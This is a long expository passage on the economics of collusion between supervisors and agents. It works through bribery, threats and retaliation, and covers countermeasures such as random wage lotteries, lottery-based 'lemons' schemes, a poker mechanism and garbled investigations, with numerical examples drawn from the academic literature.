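The principal wants the contractor to get as little as possible for refusing the officer's secret deal. Delegation achieves this automatically, because a contractor who turns down the officer gets no work. A principal that deals with the contractor directly could guarantee it a profit for refusing, but the officer would then have to match that profit in any deal. The officer would have less reason to turn down profitable lies just to keep the contractor's share small, so the two would collude more smoothly.

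The equivalence also requires secret deals to be as enforceable as legal subcontracts. If secret deals often fail, or if most officers are honest, Faure-Grimaud and colleagues expect the principal to do better by dealing with both parties.

By contrast, Celik (2009), in *Mechanism Design with Collusive Supervision*, finds that under a standard condition on how the agent's costs are distributed, delegating to the supervisor leaves the principal worse off than having no supervisor. Contracting with both the supervisor and the agent is still better for the principal than having no supervisor.

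The two papers differ in what they assume the supervisor knows. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues allow two possible costs and two signals, and each signal only makes one cost more likely. In Celik's model, as Asseyer describes it, the agent has three possible types, and the supervisor learns for certain which group the agent's type belongs to. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues left open whether their result would hold with more than two costs.

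A simpler case than Celik's model shows how a middleman can do harm. Suppose the contractor's cost is equally likely to be 100, 200 or 300, and the city values the project at 400. The officer can recognize a cost of 300 but can't tell 100 from 200. Without the officer, the city would offer the contractor 200 and gain about 133 on average. If it instead gives the officer 200 to get the job done, the officer will offer the contractor only 100 and hope to keep the rest, so the project fails whenever the cost is 200. The officer would be willing to offer 200 only if the city paid 300. Whatever the city pays the officer, its average gain is at most 100.

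Unlike in Asseyer's example, the city in this case can't charge the officer for a failed project. Asseyer finds more generally that if the principal can choose what the officer learns, delegation is best unless the officer can't afford large losses and the project is very valuable, in which case dealing with both parties is better.

These models of opinion-based reports don't let the colluding parties threaten each other. Mookherjee and Tsumagari (2023), in *Regulatory mechanism design with extortionary collusion*, add threats, where either side can commit to a damaging report if the other refuses a deal. If the agent has more bargaining power than the supervisor, hiring the supervisor is worthless, because the agent knows everything the supervisor knows and can dictate the report. If the supervisor has more, hiring one can still benefit the principal. Mookherjee and Tsumagari conclude that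 a principal should increase the verifier's bargaining power, for instance by assigning auditors instead of letting firms choose them.

This seems to conflict with the plant example, where a stronger verifier extorted more from clean owners. The results differ partly because Mookherjee and Tsumagari's principal adjusts every payment to remove the profit from both bribery and extortion, while the plant's regulator offers only a simple reward. A regulator that assigns auditors should therefore also make sure the auditors can't profit from false accusations.

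### Making reports harder to forge

Khalil and colleagues recommend relying on hard evidence wherever possible, such as camera footage of speeding drivers. The officer and the driver must also be unable to tamper with the evidence together, as they could by swapping the blood sample.

In the plant example, when reports could be forged, the principal had to pay verifiers a wage of 89 to keep them from accusing clean plants. With a sampler that nobody can tamper with, a wage of 50 and a reward of 30 are enough, and the principal never pays the reward if nobody dumps. The sampler is therefore worth buying if it costs less than 39 a year per plant.

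More frequent rechecks can also work. If the principal discovers one false report in three instead of one in five, a reward of 24 deters dumping at a wage of 50 without making false accusations profitable. If rechecks are the only way to discover a lie and never miss one, this increase requires two extra rechecks for every fifteen reports. Rechecking works only if the evidence is still there when the second inspector arrives.

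Appeals are a third option, and they work better against extortion than against bribery. Both parties to a bribe want to keep it secret, while a clean owner facing a false report has good reason to complain. Khalil and colleagues find that an honest appeals process would let the principal deter both bribery and extortion if the supervisor's expected penalty were large enough.

Such a process can be hard to provide. Khalil and colleagues quote the colonial scholar J. S. Furnivall, who wrote that officials in Burma suspected that people who complained of extortion were acting out of malice. They also cite Robert Klitgaard's account of tax assessors who deliberately set bills too high. Taxpayers could appeal, but appealing took time and effort, and many weren't sure what the correct bill was.

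## Hiding the verifier's incentives from the briber

So far, the plant owner has usually known the lowest bribe the verifier would take. If he has to guess, the deal can fail even when both sides would gain from it.

Suppose the waste is already in the river and the owner stands to lose 100 if the verifier reports him. The smallest bribe the verifier will accept is either 10 or 90, with equal probability, and only the verifier knows which. An offer just over 10 saves the owner almost 90 half the time, or about 45 on average. An offer just over 90 always works but saves him less than 10. So he makes the low offer, and half the time the verifier refuses it and reports him, even though a bribe of 95 would have left them both better off. The verifier can't prevent this by telling the owner that the minimum is 90, because a verifier who would accept 10 has every reason to say the same thing.

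In *Collusion under Asymmetric Information*, Laffont and Martimort (1997) brought this kind of bargaining failure into the theory of collusion. They argue that earlier theory had assumed either that people could not enforce secret agreements or that the principal could prevent them without any loss. They instead assumed that people can make binding deals while each knows something the other doesn't, and worked out which contracts still work despite those deals.

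This protection depends on how little the colluders know about each other. *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation* (Laffont and Martimort, 2000) studies people whose private information is positively correlated, so each can partly guess what the other knows. In that case, collusion prevents the principal from reaching the efficient outcome that would otherwise be possible. Both papers take what the colluders know as given, but a principal can also deliberately limit what they know.

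### Drawing the wage by lottery

In Ortner and Chassang's scheme, the principal draws each verifier's wage at random and tells only the verifier the result, so the owner knows only the odds. As before, the plant gains 40 by dumping and loses 100 if reported, the principal discovers one false report in five, and the owner decides how much to offer as a bribe. A fixed wage has to be 200 to deter dumping.

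Now suppose the principal pays 200 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise. An owner who dumps has two sensible choices:

- He can offer slightly more than 40, which every verifier accepts. This uses up his whole gain.
- He can offer next to nothing. Six verifiers in ten accept, and he keeps 40. The other four report him, and he ends up 60 worse off. On average he makes nothing.

Dumping no longer pays, and the average wage is 80 instead of 200.

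The principal can do better still, because this lottery is harsher than it needs to be on bribes between 0 and 40. Let *F*(*w*) be the share of verifiers who earn *w* or less. A bribe *b* works on every verifier whose expected loss from lying, 0.2*w*, is below *b*, which means every verifier earning less than 5*b*. An owner who dumps and offers *b* therefore expects

40 − 100 + (100 − *b*) × *F*(5*b*).

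To deter dumping, the principal must keep this at or below zero for every bribe the owner might try. That puts a ceiling on the share of low-paid verifiers:

*F*(*w*) ≤ 60 / (100 − 0.2*w*).

The cheapest lottery has as many low wages as the ceiling allows. It pays nothing to 60 percent of verifiers and 100 or less to 75 percent, and nobody gets more than 200. The average wage is about 46.8. For a gain *g* and a stake *s*, the general formula is

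average wage = (*g*/*q*) × [1 − ((*s* − *g*)/*g*) × ln(*s*/(*s* − *g*))].

The table shows what happens to an owner who dumps under each lottery.

| Bribe offered | Accepted, two wage levels | Owner's average result | Accepted, cheapest lottery | Owner's average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 0 | 60% | 0 | 60% | 0 |
| 10 | 60% | −6 | 67% | 0 |
| 20 | 60% | −12 | 75% | 0 |
| 30 | 60% | −18 | 86% | 0 |
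| Just above 40 | 100% | 0 | 100% | 0 |

With the cheapest lottery, the owner gains nothing from a bribe of any size, and a trivial extra payment would make complying the better choice. The calculation assumes that the owner works out these odds correctly, which laboratory experiments can test.

Unlike with a fixed wage, a higher fine now helps deter dumping, because a low bribe may fail and the plant would then have to pay the fine. If the plant stood to lose 200 instead of 100, the two-level lottery would cost 40 on average and the cheapest lottery about 21.

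Paying some verifiers nothing is unrealistic, and the verifiers in Ortner and Chassang's model accept it only because they have no better option. If every verifier must earn at least 50, the cheapest lottery pays about 78 on average, which is still well under half the fixed wage.

Ortner and Chassang show that a lottery also works alongside rewards for reporting a violation. In the plant example, the cheapest fixed contract with a reward requires a wage of about 89. Drawing the whole contract at random reduces the average wage to about 21.

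The principal can also vary scrutiny instead of pay, since the verifier cares about the product of the two. Suppose every verifier earns 100. With equal scrutiny, the principal would have to catch 40 percent of everyone's false reports to deter dumping. It could instead watch four in ten verifiers that closely and ignore the rest, which takes less than half the checking. This works as long as each verifier knows how closely the principal is watching them and the owner doesn't.

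Ortner and Chassang see something similar in Operation Ampscam in New York City, where police officers posed as electrical inspectors and arrested contractors who tried to bribe them to approve poor work. To be safe, a contractor would have had to offer a bribe big enough to tempt an undercover officer. The arrests suggest that contractors offered only the small bribes that an ordinary inspector would have taken.

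### When verifiers already differ

So far, the owner has been unsure of the verifier's incentives only because of the lottery. Real verifiers also differ in how much they dislike lying, and the owner can't see that either. Ortner and Chassang find that, in this case, adding a lottery can make things better or worse.

The result depends on how this dislike is spread across verifiers. Measure it as the bribe a verifier would want if no wage were at risk, and compare two populations:

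- In the *easygoing* population, half of verifiers would want less than 25. The share wanting *x* or less is the square root of *x*/100.
- In the *scrupulous* population, half would want more than 71. The share wanting *x* or less is (*x*/100)².

The principal can afford an average wage of 100, so it can pay every verifier 100, or pay half of them 200 and the rest nothing. The table shows how much a plant must gain from dumping before dumping is worthwhile, so a higher number means better deterrence.

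| Verifiers | Everyone earns 100 | Half earn 0, half earn 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Easygoing | 72 | 74 |
| Scrupulous | 92 | 91 |

The lottery helps when verifiers are easygoing but hurts when they are scrupulous. If everyone in the scrupulous population earns 100, a bribe of 75 wins over 30 percent of them. Under the lottery, the same bribe wins over 56 percent of the unpaid verifiers and 12 percent of the well-paid ones, or 34 percent overall. The wage cut lets the owner bribe many fairly honest people, and the raise protects fewer. Among easygoing verifiers, the raise protects more people than the cut exposes.

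The lottery helps if the cumulative distribution of dislike is concave over the whole range up to the stake, and hurts if it is convex. For other distributions, Ortner and Chassang offer a partial rule. If the owner's best bribe when everyone earns the same is no more than half the stake, some randomness will help. In the example, the best bribe is about 47 for easygoing verifiers and 73 for scrupulous ones.

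The effects in this example are also small, far smaller than the drop from 200 to 46.8. That saving came from a model in which nobody minded lying, so it is closer to a best case than a forecast.

### Why more reports can mean less crime

If an agency doesn't know how scrupulous its verifiers are, trying a lottery and counting the reports of dumping can mislead it in either direction. Suppose 100 identical plants each have their own verifier, and nobody minds lying.

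| Share of verifiers earning 200 (the rest earn nothing) | Plants that dump | Reports of dumping |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 |
| 30% | 100 | 30 |
| 40% | 0 | 0 |

An agency that receives no reports may have perfect compliance or total corruption. If plants were dumping all along, raising the share of well-paid verifiers from zero to 30 percent will make crime seem to rise. Ortner and Chassang prove that when a principal replaces equal pay with a lottery, reports and crime can each rise or fall, in any combination. They cite a study by Iyer and colleagues, which found that when more women entered local government in India, reports of crimes against women rose while the crimes themselves fell.

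They also found a way to use reports to decide whether pay should vary more or less, provided that it already varies. Suppose most verifiers earn 100, while a few earn nothing and the same number earn 200. Over a year, 2 percent of the unpaid verifiers report dumping, along with 10 percent of those who earn 100 and 24 percent of those who earn 200. If the agency had split its verifiers evenly between 0 and 200 and the owners had behaved the same way, 13 percent would have reported dumping. That is more than the current average of just over 10 percent, so the agency should move a few verifiers from the middle to the extremes. If only 14 percent of the best-paid verifiers had reported dumping, the figure for the even split would have been 8 percent, and the agency should make pay more equal.

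This works because the owners can't see anyone's pay, so they offer everyone the same bribes. If the new mix produces more reports against the same bribes, more bribes are failing and dumping is less profitable. Owners will eventually adjust their offers, but this hardly matters if the change in the mix is small, since they had already picked the best bribe they could. The agency doesn't need to know the stake, the detection probability or who has more bargaining power.

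If all verifiers currently earn the same, the agency can give a few of them different wages and look at their reports right away. An immediate rise in reports is good news, though a newspaper would probably treat it as bad news.

The test applies only to small changes. After several of them, the agency has to wait for bribes and crime to settle before measuring again, and it may end up with a policy that only a large change could improve. The test also fails if the lottery itself changes people's attitudes. Verifiers who think unequal pay is unfair may become more willing to take bribes, and owners who resent the policy may break the rules out of spite.

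### Making a bribe a bad bargain

Random wages stop the owner from dumping, but they don't stop him from paying a bribe if the verifier finds contamination anyway. If a pipe bursts despite the owner's precautions and the verifier collects a contaminated sample, a bribe of almost nothing will succeed six times in ten under the cheapest lottery. Stapenhurst and Clausen (2026), in *Turning Bribes into Lemons*, point out that this can also weaken the owner's reason to take precautions.

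Their remedy is to involve the owner in the lottery too. The simplest version they describe uses a coin toss, which the principal shows only to the verifier. The coin decides what happens if the verifier hands in the sample:

- On heads, the verifier gets 50 and the owner pays the penalty of 100.
- On tails, the verifier gets nothing and the principal waives the penalty.

If the owner offers less than 50, the verifier accepts only on tails, when the owner would have lost nothing anyway. If he offers 50 or more, the verifier always accepts, but without a bribe the owner would have lost only 50 on average. So he does best to offer nothing.

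This is the logic of George Akerlof's "market for lemons". A buyer who can't tell good used cars from bad ones suspects that anyone willing to sell cheaply has a bad one, and the market may collapse. Here, a verifier's willingness to take a small bribe is a sign that the owner didn't need to pay it.

The coin toss costs the principal 75 on average: 25 in rewards and 50 in waived penalties. Without a lottery, the principal would have to pay the verifier 100 for the sample.

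If penalties can be much larger, the principal pays almost nothing. Suppose the principal flips a coin weighted to land on heads one time in ten. On heads, the verifier gets 100 and the owner pays 1,000. On tails, no money changes hands. The owner still expects to lose 100 without a bribe, and a bribe below 100 succeeds only on tails, when the owner would have paid nothing anyway. The principal now spends 10 on average, and larger penalties would reduce that further.

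von Negenborn and Pollrich (2018), in *Sweet Lemons*, developed this approach for cases where the report is only an opinion. In their model, an agent has private information, such as a contractor's cost, and a supervisor sees a signal related to it. The principal draws the payments to both of them at random and tells only the supervisor what they are. Any outcome that the principal could achieve if the signal were public is then achievable despite collusion, and on average the supervisor earns nothing extra.

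This holds even if the supervisor knows exactly what the agent knows. In Faure-Grimaud and colleagues' model, such a supervisor was useless because the two could act as one. The lottery gives the supervisor information the agent lacks, which prevents them from doing so.

Von Negenborn and Pollrich's scheme lies between the other two. Like Ortner and Chassang, they give a secret to the supervisor alone, but they also make the agent's payment depend on it. Stapenhurst and Clausen object that the scheme needs unlimited rewards and penalties. A plant that can't pay 1,000 isn't deterred by a one-in-ten chance of owing it. They also note that von Negenborn and Pollrich show only that honest reporting is one possible equilibrium, so the parties could still settle on a corrupt one.

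### A poker game against bribery

Stapenhurst and Clausen's own scheme keeps payments limited and gives both parties a secret. Their example is a developer who will make £10m if a regulator lets him build a hotel. An auditor may find hard evidence that the hotel would harm local wildlife. To outbid the developer, the regulator could promise the auditor £10.1m for the evidence. The alternative resembles poker:

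1. The regulator privately gives the auditor and the developer a random number each, between 0 and 1. This is their hand.
2. If the auditor reports no evidence, the developer builds the hotel.
3. If the auditor hands in evidence, the regulator refuses permission and reveals both hands.
4. A player wins £10.1m if half of his or her hand is at least as high as the other player's hand. Otherwise nobody wins.

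Each player wins a quarter of the time, so the regulator pays £5.05m on average when there is evidence. The auditor and the developer could get £10m between them by hiding the evidence, but they can't agree to do it.

Suppose someone proposes splitting the £10m equally. If the other player accepts every hand, a player with a hand of 1 will win half the time, which is worth £5.05m. That is more than the £5m from splitting, so the player refuses, as does anyone with a hand above about 0.99.

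Both players can work this out. A player with a hand of 0.99 now knows that anyone still willing to split has a lower hand, so refusing again wins half the time. That player also refuses the split, then players with slightly lower hands do the same, until nobody accepts. Each player reasons that if the other wants the deal, the other probably has a weak hand, so it would be better to refuse and collect the prize.

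*Deterring Bribery with Scotch Hold 'em Poker* (Clausen and Stapenhurst, 2023) gives a shorter proof that also covers unequal splits. Let *s* be the auditor's share of the bribe money, and let *a* and *d* be the highest hands with which the auditor and the developer accept. If an auditor holding *a* refuses, the probability of beating a developer who would have accepted is *a*/(2*d*). Since the prize is slightly bigger than the bribe money, the auditor accepts only if *s* is more than *a*/(2*d*). By the same reasoning, the developer accepts only if 1 − *s* is more than *d*/(2*a*). Multiplying the two conditions gives *s*(1 − *s*) > 1/4, which is impossible because *s*(1 − *s*) is never more than 1/4. So at least one of them always refuses.

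### Beating the arbitrator

The proof assumes that the two players can only accept or reject a proposed split. They could do better with help from someone they both trust to enforce a deal. Stapenhurst and Clausen imagine the mafia in this role:

1. The mafia pays each player £1m.
2. The players tell the mafia their hands.
3. If either one has a winning hand, the mafia tells the auditor to hand in the evidence, and the winner keeps the prize.
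4. If neither does, the auditor destroys the evidence, and the mafia collects the £10m.

The players have no reason to lie about their hands, because they keep any prize they would have won and their £1m doesn't depend on what they say. The mafia makes £3m on average. Each player makes about £3.5m, compared with about £2.5m from playing honestly. The deal works because the mafia can tell exactly when the regulator's prize would go unclaimed.

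To prevent this, the regulator makes a third random draw and keeps it hidden. The regulator multiplies each player's hand by this number, which is also between 0 and 1, instead of halving it before comparing it with the other player's hand. Nobody can now predict who will win. The average cost stays at £5.05m, because each player still wins a quarter of the time.

If the mafia offers the same deal, a player with almost any hand will claim to have a great one, because handing in the evidence now always brings some chance of a prize. The mafia has to pay the players to tell the truth, and Stapenhurst and Clausen prove that these payments always exceed what it can earn from hiding evidence. The proof covers every form of negotiation an arbitrator could run, including auctions and rounds of offers and counteroffers. They took this demanding standard from Laffont and Martimort, who argued that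 a good safeguard shouldn't depend on how the colluders bargain.

They also prove that no scheme can block every such deal for less than half the stake. The table shows how the lowest possible cost of blocking a bribe depends on who gets a secret number, when the stake is 100.

| Who gets a secret number | Average cost when there is evidence |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 |
| One player, with two possible numbers | 75 |
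| One player, with any range of numbers | 63 |
| The developer and one auditor | 50 |
| The developer and two auditors | 33 |
| The developer and nine auditors | 10 |

With *n* players, the cost is the stake divided by *n*. The abstract of the 2026 paper describes the cost as inversely proportional to the number of monitors, but *n* in the proof includes the developer, so a single auditor halves the cost. The evidence stays hidden only if every player agrees to hide it. Only the player with the best hand can win, and each extra player makes it more likely that somebody has a hand worth playing. The result assumes that either all the auditors find the evidence or none do, and Stapenhurst and Clausen leave open what to pay when only some of them report it.

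These figures aren't comparable with the average wage of 46.8, because the principal pays that wage every year at every plant but pays the poker prizes only when a verifier hands in evidence. If the threat of a report stops all dumping, a plain reward for hard evidence already costs nothing, so poker can't save any money. Poker is more useful in a case like Tirole's road contract, where the inspector sometimes finds proof however well everyone behaves. With poker, the city would pay 15 on average for that proof instead of 30.

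Poker also rewards the party under inspection, which can defeat the purpose of the inspection. In one version of the hotel example, the developer can spend £2m to protect wildlife, which lowers the auditor's chance of finding evidence from 35 percent to 10 percent. He will do so only if he expects no more than £2.1m in prizes when evidence turns up, but ordinary poker gives him £2.525m. Rigging the game to deal the developer worse hands and the auditor better ones solves this problem and raises the total cost by only about 1 percent.

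### Keeping the secret

All of these schemes fail if the briber finds out what the verifier has to lose. Suppose verifiers in the two-level wage lottery could prove what they earn. A verifier earning 200 would show a pay slip to the owner of a plant that had dumped, to get an offer of just over 40. Owners would assume that anyone who didn't show one earned nothing. They would never overpay or get caught. On average, they would spend about 16 on bribes and make a profit of 24 from dumping.

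Verifiers who can't prove what they are paid gain nothing by talking about it, because an unpaid verifier would also want to seem expensive to bribe. Ortner and Chassang suggest varying scrutiny instead of wages, partly to deny verifiers this proof, since a contract is unlikely to state how closely the principal is watching them. Varying scrutiny also avoids paying people unequally for the same work. Alternatively, the principal can base pay on things that only the principal and the verifier know, such as how many violations the verifier has reported before.

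In the poker scheme, the regulator can give each player a set of fake cards, so showing someone a card proves nothing. The regulator must also make sure the players look at their hands, because two players who agreed not to look would have no reason to refuse a fair split.

The principal can cheat too. Once owners believe in the wage lottery, the principal would spend least by paying every verifier nothing, but owners who suspected this would start dumping. Ortner and Chassang propose fixing the total budget first. A principal who has to spend 8,000 on 100 verifiers gains nothing by underpaying them. In one version of von Negenborn and Pollrich's mechanism, every draw has the same expected cost, so the principal doesn't care which one comes up. Von Negenborn and Pollrich also note that some organizations already keep this kind of secret. When the European Union audits a company under its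 research program, the company can't tell whether the audit is routine or prompted by something suspicious in its accounts.

But someone still has to run the lottery, and that person might take bribes too. Stapenhurst and Clausen admit that their design no longer needs an auditor who can't be bribed only because it assumes an honest casino to run the lottery. They suggest cryptography could eventually do the casino's job. A method for playing poker by exchanging encrypted messages has existed since 1982, but it doesn't stop players from proving to each other what they hold. Some electronic voting systems stop voters from proving how they voted, so that they can't sell their votes, and Stapenhurst and Clausen expect a similar technique would work for poker.

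Repeated dealings are harder to handle. A player who refuses a bribe in the poker scheme does only slightly better than one who accepts, because the regulator saves money by keeping the extra to £0.1m. An auditor who expects to meet the same developer every year may give up that gain to keep a reputation for being easy to deal with. Assigning auditors at random would help, but not in an industry with three big firms and four auditors. Stapenhurst and Clausen suggest combining several projects into one game, though they haven't worked out how.

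A plant owner and verifier who know each other well may also agree on the bribe before the violation. The owner then risks nothing by making a low offer, because he can choose not to dump if the verifier refuses. Ortner and Chassang find that a wage lottery is still worthwhile, but the best one now allows some dumping. For example, paying half the verifiers 100 and the rest nothing costs 50 on average and stops half the dumping. If owners could see the wages, stopping half the dumping would cost twice as much.

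Stapenhurst and Clausen model a mafia that can enforce any agreement but can't punish a player who turns down its offer. They leave open whether any design would stop a mafia that could punish refusals.

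## Threats and retaliation against verifiers

An agent has to pay a bribe when it works, but has to carry out a threat only when the verifier doesn't give in. In 2002, Colombia's main guerrilla group demanded that 463 mayors resign and threatened them with kidnapping and murder. Dal Bó and colleagues report that two months later, two mayors were dead and 222 had resigned.

### What a threat does to the price

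In the plant example, a verifier who earns 200 and faces a one-in-five chance of discovery wants a bribe of at least 40 to lie. A bribe that size would take everything the owner gains by dumping. If the verifier expects harm worth 30 after a truthful report, a bribe just over 10 is enough, and the owner keeps almost 30.

To deter dumping again, the principal has to put enough of the verifier's pay at risk to cover both the owner's gain and the harm:

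0.2*w* = 40 + 30, so *w* = 350.

Each extra unit of expected harm adds 5 to the necessary wage, or 20 if the principal discovers only one false report in twenty. The owner can raise the threat without spending anything, as long as it works. If he doubles the expected harm to 60, the wage must rise to 500.

The strength of a threat depends on how much more harm the verifier expects from telling the truth than from lying. Suppose the owner can do 100 units of damage to the verifier's career. He does it after 40 percent of truthful reports and after 10 percent of false ones, because he sometimes wrongly suspects that the verifier told the truth. The expected harm is then 40 for a truthful report and 10 for a false one, so telling the truth adds 30. If the owner couldn't tell truthful reports from false ones, he would be equally likely to retaliate after either, and the threat wouldn't change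 what the verifier reports.

A threat also works only if the verifier believes it. Once the report is in, hurting the verifier can't undo it and may get the owner into more trouble. A drug cartel that deals with dozens of judges still has a reason to follow through, because it has a reputation to keep up, so its threats are easy to believe. The owner of a single plant may have no such reason. His most believable threats are probably the ones he loses nothing by carrying out, such as giving next year's audit contract to someone else.

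### Combining bribes and threats

Dal Bó and colleagues model a group that wants a favor from an official, offers a bribe for agreeing, and threatens punishment for refusing. They assume the official believes both the offer and the threat. Some officials will refuse anyway, because they are incorruptible or because someone is watching them, and the group then has to carry out the punishment.

Suppose a smuggler wants a customs officer to let a shipment through. The risk of getting caught and a guilty conscience would together cost the officer 40, so the bribe and the threat must add up to 40. One officer in five always refuses. Severe punishments are disproportionately expensive for the smuggler. Harm worth 15 to the officer costs 15 to inflict, but harm worth 30 costs 60.

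| Threat | Bribe | Smuggler's average cost | Shipment must be worth at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 32 | 40 |
| 15 | 25 | 23 | 29 |
| 30 | 10 | 20 | 25 |
| 40 | 0 | 21 | 27 |

The smuggler does best with a threat of 30 and a bribe of 10. Threats make bribes smaller and corruption more common, since it is now profitable to smuggle shipments worth between 25 and 40. Dal Bó and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why people seem to pay so little for valuable political favors. An investigator who finds only a small bribe shouldn't assume that the official was greedy or that the favor was minor.

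Threats take more resources when some officers are honest, because the smuggler has to punish those who refuse. If half of all officers refused, the smuggler's best threat would fall from 30 to 7.5.

### Who is willing to do the job

An officer who accepts the smuggler's offer gets a bribe of 10 and bears a cost of 40. One who refuses suffers harm worth 30. Either way, the job is worth 30 less than its wage. If it pays 100, anyone who could earn more than 70 elsewhere will turn it down. Without the threat, the bribe would be 40, which exactly covers the officer's cost, so the job would still be worth 100.

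Dal Bó and colleagues conclude that threats lead to less able people holding office. Earlier economists had worried instead that bribes would draw talented people out of productive work and into government. The conclusion about threats assumes that people choose jobs for what they expect to get out of them and that abler people earn more elsewhere. It does not account for people who take dangerous posts out of a sense of duty.

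Cheaper bribes can make officials worse off. Groups that already use threats will rely on them less, but groups that previously couldn't afford to corrupt anyone will start making threats too.

A government could offer higher pay to make up for the danger, but Dal Bó and colleagues expect that the necessary wages may be very high where threats involve violence, and that limiting the threats may be cheaper. Colombian court employees who went on strike in 1989 asked for bulletproof vests, armored cars and metal detectors instead of better pay. In the Italian study *Plata y Plomo*, corruption fell because politicians in office behaved differently, not because voters chose better ones, which gives little reason to expect higher pay to attract better people.

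Some threats work through the courts or the press. Dal Bó and Di Tella (2003), in *Capture by Threat*, argue that the public may be right to ignore bad press about a politician's private life, which would make smear campaigns less useful. A government can give officials immunity from lawsuits, but this protects corrupt officials as well as honest ones.

Suppose an official earns a wage of 100 and would want 20 to make up for the guilt of taking a bribe. A company threatens a lawsuit that would cost the official 50. The courts catch some share of bribe-takers, who lose both the wage and the bribe, and they throw out the same share of false lawsuits.

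| Share caught or thrown out | Bribe needed without immunity | Bribe needed with immunity |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 20 |
| 60% | 150 | 20 |

Legal immunity helps where courts are bad but hurts where they are good. Dal Bó and colleagues find that this still holds when the company can adjust its threat. They give the example of Mario Blejer, who ran Argentina's central bank during the 2002 crisis. He asked for legal immunity for the bank's leadership, partly because he was struggling to recruit directors, and resigned after Congress refused.

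### How an investigation exposes the verifier

An owner needs some idea of who reported him to retaliate against a verifier. Anonymous reporting often fails to hide this, because only one or two people could have known what was reported. If a police officer takes a bribe on patrol, the only witness may be the officer's partner.

*Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014; final version published in 2019 as *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*) studies what a principal can do in this situation. In the model, the owner never sees the report, only whether investigators arrive, and he can punish the verifier if they do.

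If the regulator investigates every accused plant and no others, an investigation proves that the verifier reported the plant. The owner threatens the verifier with severe punishment if investigators come, so the verifier says nothing. No investigators come, the owner never has to carry out the threat, and the regulator hears of no dumping.

The regulator can prevent this by sometimes investigating without an accusation and sometimes ignoring one, so that the verifier can blame an investigation on chance. Chassang and Padró i Miquel call this *garbling* the verifier's information.

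This example leaves out wages and the chance that a false report is discovered. The owner gains 40 by dumping but then loses 100 if investigators come, while an investigation costs a clean plant nothing. The verifier gets a reward of 25 when investigators confirm an accusation. Inflicting 1 unit of harm on the verifier costs the owner 2.

| Accused plants investigated | Other plants investigated | Harm needed to silence the verifier | Owner's result from dumping |
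|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 25 | +40 |
| 100% | 20% | 31 | +7.5 |
| 40% | 20% | 50 | 0 |

In the second row, the owner can no longer silence the verifier for free. Investigators come one time in five even when the verifier stays silent, and the owner then loses 100 and has to carry out a threat that costs him about 62. His average cost is 32.5, which still leaves him a profit.

In the third row, the regulator stops the dumping by acting on *fewer* accusations:

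1. Reporting earns the verifier 10 on average, which is a 40 percent chance of the reward of 25.
2. Reporting raises the chance of an investigation, and so of punishment, by only 20 percentage points. The owner therefore has to threaten harm worth 50 to outweigh the 10.
3. That harm would cost the owner 100 to inflict. With a one-in-five chance of an investigation even if the verifier stays silent, he expects to lose 20 from the investigation and 20 from the punishment.
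4. The total of 40 cancels his gain from dumping. If he lets the verifier report him instead, he has a 40 percent chance of losing 100, which comes to the same amount.

A slightly higher rate of investigation would make complying the better choice. More generally, if the verifier's reward is *v* and the regulator investigates accused plants λ times as often as others, the owner must threaten harm of *v*λ/(λ − 1) to keep the verifier silent. As λ gets closer to 1, the owner can infer less from an investigation about what the verifier did, so the threat has to be larger.

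The owner could instead promise the verifier money if no investigators come. In the third row, he would have to promise 50 and pay it four times in five, an average of 40, while the threat costs him only 20 on average. Chassang and Padró i Miquel assume that owners use only threats. They show that if retaliation costs the owner little enough and investigations rarely have consequences he can see, he does best not to pay a verifier just because he has seen nothing happen. He might still pay if he saw strong signs that the verifier had kept quiet.

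A change in British accounting regulation may show the same effect. Until 2004, the Financial Reporting Review Panel investigated companies' accounts only after a credible complaint, and it received about four complaints a year. It then began investigating 180 to 270 companies a year on its own initiative, and complaints rose to about 50 a year. Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest that auditors became more willing to report their own clients once an investigation no longer suggested that they had complained. They call this an anecdote because Europe was also changing its accounting standards at the time.

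### Using complaints to set the policy

A regulator usually won't know how much the owner gains by dumping or what he can do to the verifier, and can't determine either from the number of complaints. Chassang and Padró i Miquel prove that the complaint rate under a single policy is consistent with any amount of wrongdoing, from none to universal. They cite a study of eBay in which 99.1 percent of feedback was positive, and they think fear of retaliation had made that feedback almost meaningless.

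They recommend that the regulator first make investigations uninformative enough that verifiers start to complain. It should then investigate more often, keeping the ratio between the two rates the same, until complaints fall.

Suppose the regulator oversees 100 plants like the one in the example, each with its own verifier.

| Accused plants investigated | Other plants investigated | Plants that dump | Complaints |
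|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 100 | 0 |
| 20% | 10% | 100 | 100 |
| 40% | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 100% | 20% | 100 | 0 |

The regulator starts with the settings in the first row and receives no complaints. When it switches to those in the second row, it receives many, although no more plants are dumping than before. Doubling both rates then stops the dumping and the complaints.

The last row shows why the ratio matters. A regulator that moves from the second row to the last is tougher on every plant, accused or not. Complaints disappear, but only because owners now find it worthwhile to silence the verifiers.

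When the ratio stays the same, the harm needed to silence a verifier doesn't change, so a verifier's message changes only if the owner's behavior has changed. The regulator can then use reports it can't verify to estimate how much wrongdoing there is. If complaints fall from 35 per 100 plants to 10 when both rates double, at least 25 plants must have stopped dumping. So at least 25 were dumping before, and no more than 75 can be dumping now.

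These limits are loose, but they hold for any mix of owners and verifiers, including verifiers who lie to hurt an honest owner. A rise in complaints also gives a limit. If complaints rise by 25 at the same ratio, at least 25 plants must have stopped dumping, perhaps because their owners no longer bother to silence a hostile verifier.

The estimate assumes that everyone has adjusted to the new policy. Chassang and Padró i Miquel recommend checking it against direct measurements of wrongdoing, even if the regulator can afford only a few.

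### Garbling the report itself

A regulator may find it hard to ignore an accusation it has read, and may be tempted to stop investigating plants that nobody has accused. Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest garbling the verifier's message before the regulator sees it. For example, the verifier could enter an answer on a device that records a complaint 40 percent of the time if the answer is an accusation and 20 percent of the time if it is "no violation." The regulator then investigates every recorded complaint.

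The regulator can still work out what share of verifiers made an accusation. If the device records complaints about 26 percent of plants, that share is (26 − 20)/(40 − 20), or 30 percent.

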